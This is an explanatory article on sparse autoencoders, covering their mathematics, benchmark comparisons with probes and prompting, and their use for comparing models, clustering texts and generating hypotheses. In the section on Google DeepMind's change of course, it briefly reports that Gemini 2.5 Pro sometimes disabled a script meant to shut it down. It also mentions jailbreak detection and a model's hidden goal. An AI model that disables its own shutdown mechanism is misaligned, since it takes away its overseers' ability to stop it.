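# Sparse autoencoders for comparing language models, clustering texts and generating hypotheses

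## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a short list of active features, most of which a person can describe in words. One feature may be active on Arabic text, another on legal terms, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers developed the method to find out how language models work inside, and now also use it to compare models, sort collections of text and look for patterns in data.

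### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that point in the model. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early SAE work, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token.

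These vectors hold a lot of information about the text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a linear transformation of a word's activation can recover the word's part of speech, or the noun a pronoun refers to. But this method requires knowing what to look for. The obvious way to try to list everything an activation holds is to work out what each of its numbers represents, one at a time.

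The plan mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to mean anything, because no operation there treats the individual axes as special. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and the model would behave the same.

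### Superposition

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each with its own direction. This is possible because a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. When one concept is present, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, since two overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

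Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to visualize. They trained a network to compress five artificial properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored extra properties in the same two dimensions when the properties were rare, even though their representations then overlapped. A purely linear network never stored extra properties, however rare they were.

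It is less certain whether large language models do the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one kind, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

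Using features to describe texts doesn't depend much on why the model's own neurons respond to a mix of concepts. A feature that is active on questions and inactive on other text can be used to detect questions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a long list. An SAE tries to recover both the list and, for each activation, the few entries in use. Its encoder computes

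z = ReLU(Ex + b)

where x is the activation, E is a matrix with one row per feature, b is a set of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry per feature: zero if the feature is inactive, otherwise its strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x′ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and c is a fixed offset. The features and their directions make up the dictionary, which has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main run and into 131,072 in their largest.

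With so many directions to choose from, there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum, so training needs a preference among them. The loss supplies it:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature strengths times a constant λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The sum of strengths stands in for the number of active features, which changes in jumps and so has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Researchers usually hold every column of D at length one, because otherwise the SAE could cut the penalty without switching off any features by halving all its strengths and doubling the length of every column.

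To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the activations at one layer, and adjust E, b, D and c until the loss stops falling. The language model does not change, and the researchers don't specify which concepts the features should represent. The features therefore have no labels at first. A person or, as is now usual, another language model has to read the texts on which a feature is active and write a label for it.

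### An example by hand

In this example, the activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 2), and the dictionary has four features with invented labels. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The "match" is the dot product of a feature's direction with x, and the offset c is zero.

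| Feature | Direction | Match | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal language | (1, 0) | 3.0 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| 2. Asks a question | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.4 | −1.15 | 2.25 |
| 3. Mentions a cat | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Written in French | (0, −1) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two active features represent the token as part of a legal question. The decoder adds 1.25 × (1, 0) and 2.25 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (2.6, 1.8). This misses the true activation by (0.4, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Without the biases, the reconstruction would overshoot to (5.04, 2.72), because features 1 and 2 overlap and each match includes a share of the other feature.

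With λ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 and the total loss is 3.0. Strengths of 1.5 and 2.5 would reconstruct (3, 2) exactly, but they add up to 4, which gives a higher loss of 3.2. Features 2 and 4 could also reconstruct the activation exactly, as an odd French question, with strengths of 5 and 2 and a loss of 5.6. The penalty rightly steers the SAE away from the French reading, but it also pulls the correct strengths below their proper values, which is known as shrinkage.

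### TopK and its relatives

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its TopK encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the SAE trains on reconstruction error alone. With k = 2, features 1 and 2 in the example would take their correct strengths of 1.5 and 2.5, and there would be no error. With k = 1, the best fit would use feature 2 alone at a strength of 3.4, with an error of 1.44. With TopK, researchers also don't have to search for the right λ, because k sets the number of active features directly.

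TopK's weakness is that it uses the same k for every token, however much or little there is to describe. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so one token may use a single feature and another more than 80. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) learns a threshold for each feature, removes values below it and leaves those above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active features instead of their strengths. Matryoshka SAEs (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) train nested dictionaries together, each of which must rebuild the activation by itself, so that the features form a hierarchy from coarse to fine.

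These designs are hard to rank. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every k they tried. But when they put the reconstructed activations back into the model, BatchTopK harmed its predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16, the smallest setting. Barez and colleagues add that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on later tasks. Better reconstruction with fewer active features is not always useful either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation, but would explain nothing.

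### From sparse coding to GPT-4

The idea is older than language models. Neuroscientists had proposed that the brain represents what it perceives with a few active signals out of many. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries of this kind from natural images, and the entries resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every data point, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through its encoder. The encoder is weaker than classical sparse coding, but Bricken and colleagues also preferred it because a stronger method might recover structure that the language model itself cannot access.

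*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) traces a precedent for using SAEs on text to 2018, when Trifonov and colleagues built sparse, interpretable sentence embeddings. The current interest began in the autumn of 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models. They found the features easier to explain than single neurons or the components produced by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the final one. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a much more detailed study of a one-layer model.

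It was unclear at first whether SAEs would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features were active on the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

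Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The SAE's features evidently left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage with that of deleting the activations altogether. That score overstates how well the SAE works.

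Most people who use SAEs today don't need to train one on this scale, because pretrained SAEs are available for open models. Examples include Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can browse them on the website Neuronpedia.

### From explaining a model to describing data

All of this work used features as evidence about the model. To show that a feature plays a part in the model's computation, researchers have to change its strength and see whether the output changes as expected, and even then they may have found a route to that output that the model does not normally use. An SAE can also be used to describe text. When the language model processes any text, including text written by a person or another model, the SAE returns a list of the concepts that appear to be in it. For this purpose, the features only need to track what is in the text. Researchers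 have also trained SAEs on embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole passage, and here they may have no interest in how the embedding model works.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are strongest at finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. These concepts may be ordinary. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

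Used this way, an SAE can help with three tasks. The first is finding how two models differ, either by counting which features appear more often in one model's outputs or by comparing the two models' activations directly, for instance with a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns a single dictionary for both. The second is grouping or retrieving texts by a property the user chooses, such as tone, whereas ordinary embeddings tend to reflect topic. The third is generating hypotheses about data. For example, given headlines and the clicks each received, a researcher can find the features that best predict clicks, label them, and test them as possible explanations.

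## Deciding whether a sparse autoencoder suits the question

An SAE is worth using only if no simpler method works as well. In early 2025, two large comparisons found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and steering models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research. Meanwhile, other researchers were getting good results with SAEs on different problems. Peng and colleagues argue that both sets of results are right because they come from different kinds of task.

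### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Checking whether a text mentions dogs and making a model less sycophantic both act on a known concept, because somebody has chosen the concept before the task begins. Asking what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress is a discovery task, since the answer is itself a concept that the researcher has to find.

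They cite another example of discovery, from work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". A researcher testing a fixed list of concepts would probably not have included rabbits.

SAEs should do better at discovery than at detecting known concepts, for two reasons. First, someone who can already name a concept can write a prompt about it or collect labelled examples, and both are strong alternatives to an SAE. Second, a feature's errors matter less in discovery. If a feature misses a third of the dogs, a dog detector built on it will miss them too. But if an equally incomplete feature suggests that how-to headlines get more clicks, the researcher can test the idea without the feature by labelling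 every headline directly as how-to or not.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on known concepts using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy and whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. The baseline probes used this raw activation, with five methods ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

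The researchers then tested whether adding SAE probes to the toolkit would help someone who always picks the method with the best validation score. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

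Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although they had expected SAEs to do better in these harder conditions. SAE probes also often generalized worse to test texts that differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

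How well SAE probes compare with a baseline depends a lot on how much effort researchers put into the baseline. An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they let the baseline draw on the whole text too.

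This is partly because an SAE computes its features and reconstruction only from the activation. Anyone with a good classifier for the reconstruction x′ could get the same results from the raw activation x by running the SAE first. The reconstruction therefore contains no more information about any label y than the activation does, or I(x′; y) ≤ I(x; y). It can contain less, because two activations that differ only in something the dictionary lacks can have the same reconstruction.

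Despite this, SAE probes could still do better, because a probe with 20 training examples can't use everything in an activation and might learn faster if the same information came sorted into readable features. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for this advantage and did not find it with current SAEs.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. For the detection test, GPT-4o mini wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without it used a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, each method was used to make Gemma 2 include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives a zero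 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

These are averages over two layers each of the 2B and 9B models. Difference in means simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, giving a direction that can be used to detect the concept or steer the model.

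Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples, instead of trusting its automatic label, raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the labels and not from the dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. This also affects discovery, which relies on reading the same kind of labels. Even with the better choice of feature, the SAE only matched counting words.

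The steering result is less settled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features differently, by running posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and matching each feature to the user-assigned tag that best fitted where it was active. On several of the forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. However, they kept only the best matches between features and tags. Their result shows that an SAE can steer well towards a concept for which it has a good feature, but it may not have one for the concept a user wants.

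### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind also got a negative result. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on unfamiliar datasets and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

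The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to measure how much information the SAE had lost. The loss made little difference on familiar prompts, where the AUC of these probes was about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the raw activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower.

In 2025 the team announced that it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research, citing this experiment and work by Kantamneni, Wu and others, including a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Smith and colleagues did not call SAEs useless, and had used one to discover that their harmless prompts contained questions while their harmful ones were all instructions, a flaw that a probe could have exploited.

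Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiment did not test how well SAEs break activations into concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier restricted to a few clean concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same about their own study. The DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, that the gap was large, and that their decision rested on several failures, not just this one. These are fair reasons for moving staff to other work, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what SAEs can find.

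The team changed course more broadly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), giving up its aim of almost completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of concrete tasks and the simplest method that works. For example, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had "become a big convert to probes".

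The Google DeepMind team still makes SAEs, and in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* it released them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they did this because of a surge in work that uses SAEs to study how models behave. The team still rates SAEs highly for unsupervised discovery, but it recommends building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study.

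### Does the distinction predict anything?

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of these results were available, so it is expected to fit them. A better test is how well it accounts for exceptions and later work.

SAEs have had some successes with known concepts. Cywiński and Deja used them to remove concepts from image generators, Arad and colleagues improved steering by choosing features more carefully, and Nguyen and colleagues found advantages in cost. An SAE also outperformed other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard most such successes as niche. Simple methods still do better in the larger comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3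 on SAE features, although the two used different layers. Jørgensen and Hansen's improved steering also did worse than prompting.

There is less evidence for the claim about unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries with SAE features. A feature active on ungrammatical sentences led them to find many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. Another, active on punctuation, led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. But they then showed that they could find the same flaws by looking at the examples an ordinary probe scored highest. Marks mentions a similar case, in which searching the training data by meaning worked well for uncovering a model's hidden goal. The best evidence for SAEs comes from hypothesis generation, where a method called HypotheSAEs beat prompting and topic models in its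 developers' tests.

Marks is most interested in cases where the concept is known but nobody has data that isolate it. Suppose a classifier is meant to recognise professions from biographies, but every nurse in its training data is a woman and every professor is a man. No example separates gender from profession, but a researcher can still find the features labelled as gender and switch them off. This suggests that whether researchers have labelled examples matters more than whether they know the concept. But such cases may be rare, because a language model can write labelled examples for a fraction of a cent each, as in AxBench. On a real version of the biography task, deleting gendered words also worked well.

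Peng and colleagues discuss two alternative views. One is that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, so being useful for discovery is no reason to invest more in SAEs. The other is that the division between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones is too sharp, and that SAEs may yet prove useful for both. The evidence gives some support to the second view. So far, the distinction has been better at predicting where SAEs do worse than other methods than where they do better. An SAE may do well on a discovery task, but the researcher still has to compare it with a simpler method.

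### Choosing a method

| Task | Where to start | When to try something else |
|---|---|---|
| Detect or count a concept that can be named | Prompt a language model to label the texts | If there are too many texts to label this way, train a probe on a labelled sample |
| Make a model's outputs show a named concept | Prompting | If prompts fail or users can override them, try fine-tuning or difference in means |
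| Find similar texts, or predict an outcome without explaining it | Dense embeddings | If the reasons matter, or similarity should mean something other than topic, try an SAE |
| Get an overview of the subjects in a collection | A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together | If the interest is in tone, style or other things that word groups miss, try an SAE |
| Find concepts that nobody can name in advance | Show a language model some of the texts and ask what stands out | If its answers are vague or miss too much, use an SAE |

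An SAE is more attractive when there are many questions to answer about the same collection, because one set of features can be used for all of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons to choose an SAE.

Researchers can also use the methods in sequence. Once an SAE has found a promising concept, the concept is known, so the advice in the first row applies. A language model can label fresh texts for that concept, and researchers can run the final test on those labels without the SAE.

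## Turning texts into labelled features

Comparing, grouping and explaining texts with an SAE all start with the same steps. A researcher chooses an SAE, uses it to turn each document into a single vector with one entry per feature (the document's SAE embedding), and labels each feature with what it represents. Errors in these steps affect every later result and are easy to miss, because a wrong label usually sounds as plausible as a right one.

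### Choosing the SAE

One option is to use a large, general SAE that someone else has trained. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one with 65,536 features, which Goodfire trained on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is the reader model, which processes the texts to be described. The researchers used the same SAE on film descriptions, biology abstracts and answers from GPT-5.

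The other option is to train a small SAE on dense embeddings of one's own texts. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings in 2024 to guide searches by meaning, and Movva, Peng and colleagues adopted the idea for HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). They used an OpenAI model to embed each text as a vector of 1,536 numbers, then split the vectors into features with a TopK SAE. Their SAEs had between 32 and 4,096 features, which was enough because each SAE covered only one kind of text. For 114,000 excerpts from speeches in Congress, the whole procedure took 18 minutes, including training the SAE on one GPU, and cost $1.29 in language model fees.

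The size of a small SAE affects how specific its features are. With 16 features, an SAE for restaurant reviews might have a single feature for mentions of price, while with 32 it might have separate ones for high and low prices. Movva and colleagues tried several sizes and kept the one whose features best predicted the outcome of interest on validation texts. For headlines, where both broad and narrow features were useful, they trained two SAEs and used the features of both.

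A general SAE needs no training, often comes with labels, and shows which words in a text activate each feature. It may also detect properties that a dense embedding loses. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict, from the dense embeddings of 10,000 chatbot responses, which features of the Llama SAE were active in each response. Some features were much harder to predict than others that were equally common, although their labels were about as accurate. They suspect that embeddings lose very specific properties, which may concern only a few words, and very generic ones such as grammar.

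But a general SAE may have no feature for the property that matters. In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid some Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection to see whether an SAE would reveal the link between Croatian and emojis. An SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, did not. None of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic".

A small SAE uses all its features for the collection at hand, but it needs enough texts to learn from. With about 14,000 headlines, Movva and colleagues found that SAE features predicted clicks clearly worse than the embeddings did (the AUC was 0.08 lower), and a larger SAE did not help.

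### Features for whole passages

Most SAEs for language models work on one token at a time, and many of their features respond to particular words or bits of grammar. In 2026 two groups instead averaged the activations over a passage and trained SAEs on the averages. Averaging preserves topic and tone, which are present at many positions, and removes most of the detail of single tokens.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over each turn of a conversation. Training on 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs. In one example, a chatbot answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for wrong answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE picked up the digits and the numerical reasoning but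 not the mistake. The researchers chose their examples by hand to show the contrast, but a language model judge also rated turn-averaged features as describing turns more completely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, did the same with chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text, and compared the resulting SAE with token-level SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and had a judge identify those that represented a stable concept rather than just a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. The judge counted 34.8% of the features from the chunk-level SAE as stable concepts, compared with 17.2% from a standard token-level one. They also looked for backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", a chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the backtracking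 passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%.

A variant called Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk instead of reconstructing its own. This favours what the two chunks share, which is more often their subject than their wording. Given a passage, Cross-Chunk ranked another passage from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, even though the two shared few words. The best token-level SAE did so 64.1% of the time.

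An ordinary SAE does not work nearly as well on averages. Der and colleagues found that their token-level SAE had a relative error of 0.16 on single tokens but 0.36 on turn averages, which it was not trained on. The SAE trained on averages had an error of 0.10. Anyone who wants passage-level features therefore has to train and label a new SAE. Averaging also tends to miss things that occur only once, since a single insult in a long answer hardly changes the mean.

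### From tokens to documents

A token-level SAE returns one list of feature strengths per token, so a document of 500 tokens produces 500 lists. Combining them into one vector is called pooling. Jiang and colleagues use max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength in the document. The main alternatives are to add or average the strengths. Researchers can then binarise the result, replacing each strength with 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

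Here is an example with invented strengths for the text "Can cats sue", in which each word is one token.

| Feature | Can | cats | sue | Maximum | Sum | Maximum above 0? | Maximum above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks a question | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions a cat | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Written in French | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

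Max-pooling makes the cat feature twice as strong as the question feature, because one word is unmistakably about a cat. Their sums are equal, because the question feature is active throughout the text. The French feature is slightly active on "sue", which is also a French word, so a threshold of zero marks the text as French. A threshold of 1 removes this error, but on other texts it might also remove weak activations for a concept that is present.

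Binarising works well for counting the documents that have a property. Jiang and colleagues binarise before comparing collections, but keep the activation strengths when ranking documents by how well they match a query.

Text length can distort any of these comparisons except those that use averages. Sums grow with the number of tokens. Maxima and binarised values do too, because a longer text gives each feature more chances to be active. If a feature is wrongly active on one token in 1,000, at random, it will appear in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. So if one model writes longer answers than another, many features will seem more common in its answers for this reason alone. Cutting the texts to the same length is a simple check.

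The evidence on pooling mostly favours sums, though it comes from other tasks. Der and colleagues listed the strongest token-level features in single turns and found by inspection that sums captured a turn's general character far more reliably than maxima. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features for document search, reports a small but consistent loss from max-pooling, probably because max-pooling discards repeated weaker activations. Neither result shows how best to count differences between collections, and maxima may still be better for a property that appears in only one sentence.

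Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested binarising on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and jailbreaks. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1. This took less computation than the best alternative they tried, which used only the strongest features at each token, and worked about as well. It also beat a probe on the model's raw activations, but that probe used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE's advantage from pooling shrinks when the baseline can also use the whole text.

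An SAE trained on dense embeddings needs no pooling, because each text has only one vector. Long texts still need splitting. Movva and colleagues cut speeches into pieces of ten sentences and used at most five pieces per speech, so that a few long speeches would not dominate.

### Writing the labels

To label a feature, researchers show a language model some texts that activate the feature and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common that the second lacks. Jiang and colleagues use ten of each. They mark the active tokens and tell the model to consider the preceding words too, because the feature may be responding to those.

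In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed treating a label as a classifier that predicts whether a feature is active. For a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI found that labels tend to be too narrow when the model is given only the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Sampling texts from the whole range of strengths gave labels that also held for weaker activations.

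Movva and colleagues use texts on which the feature is weakly active as negative examples. These hard negatives are likely to resemble the positive examples, so the label has to be more precise to exclude them. By contrast, if a feature is active on complaints about refunds and the negative examples are random reviews, even a broad label like "complains about something" may separate the two groups well.

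In practice, the benefit is unclear. In a test on 100 features from restaurant reviews, the procedure did no better overall than the common method, which contrasts the texts that activate a feature most strongly with random ones. The common method gave narrower labels. The two procedures also used different positive examples, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives.

Other choices made more difference. The table shows how changes to the standard procedure affected the average F1 score, a measure of label fidelity. The standard procedure shows GPT-4o ten positive and ten negative texts, repeats this with new samples to get three candidate labels, and keeps the best one.

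| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate label instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| 10 example texts in total instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts in total instead of 20 | No effect |
| One list of texts sorted by strength instead of two groups | −0.06 |
| Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step | −0.03, not significant |

### Scoring a label

To score a candidate label, Movva and colleagues take 100 texts on which the feature is strongly active and 100 on which it is weakly active. A cheaper language model then classifies each text by whether the label applies. The texts should exclude any that the first model was given when it generated the label.

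Suppose the label is "asks the reader a question", and it applies to 90 of the strongly active texts and 30 of the weakly active ones. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, the share of texts matching the label on which the feature is strongly active. Its recall is 90/100 = 0.90, the share of strongly active texts that the label covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

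This is less impressive than it looks, because a label that applied to every text would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

F1 also depends on how common the feature is in the sample. For example, a label might apply to 90% of the texts on which a feature is active and to 3% of the rest. On a sample with 100 texts of each kind, its F1 is 0.93. If the feature is active on only 100 of 10,000 texts, the label applies to 90 of those and to 297 others, and its F1 falls to 0.37. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the samples are similar.

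Movva and colleagues count weakly active texts as negatives, but the same texts would be positives in an analysis that binarises activations at zero. A label can score well under the first definition and badly under the second, so researchers should score labels with the threshold they use in their analysis.

Fidelity affects later results. Movva and colleagues wrote ten labels for each of 20 features that predicted restaurant ratings. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best label of each feature and 0.53 for the worst. They then had a language model apply the labels to new reviews and used its answers to predict the ratings. The best labels explained 76% of the variance and the worst 61%. For one feature, the best label, about disputes over bills and refunds, was related to ratings, but the worst, about the restaurant responding to any problem or complaint, was not.

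### Training a model to write labels

These methods use a general-purpose language model to write labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead train a model for this task in *SAEExplainer*. They insert the feature's direction into the model's own activations, at a placeholder in the prompt, rather than showing it example texts. They first train the model to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate labels for each new feature, and a second model writes texts to match each candidate. The researchers run these texts through the original model to measure how strongly the feature responds. They then train the labelling model to prefer candidates whose texts activated the feature strongly over plausible candidates whose texts did not.

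At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting labels scored 46.1 on a test of whether texts written from a label activate the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels, from GPT-4o mini, scored 21.0, and labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0. Using a stronger general-purpose model therefore gives about three-quarters of the improvement without special training.

The test also closely resembles the training. For describing documents, it matters more whether a label identifies the texts that activate its feature. On a measure of this, labels from He and colleagues' method scored 77.3 at the same layer, compared with 77.0 for GPT-5's labels. At another layer, the scores were 84.3 and 86.3. Their method had a larger lead over GPT-5 on Gemma 2 27B.

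### When labels are wrong or missing

Ready-made labels usually come from data other than the texts being studied. Goodfire based its labels on chatbot conversations, and they don't always fit what a feature responds to in other texts. One feature had a label about poetic descriptions of natural phenomena. When Jiang and colleagues relabelled the feature using the model responses they were studying, the new label was about treating objects and settings as if they were alive.

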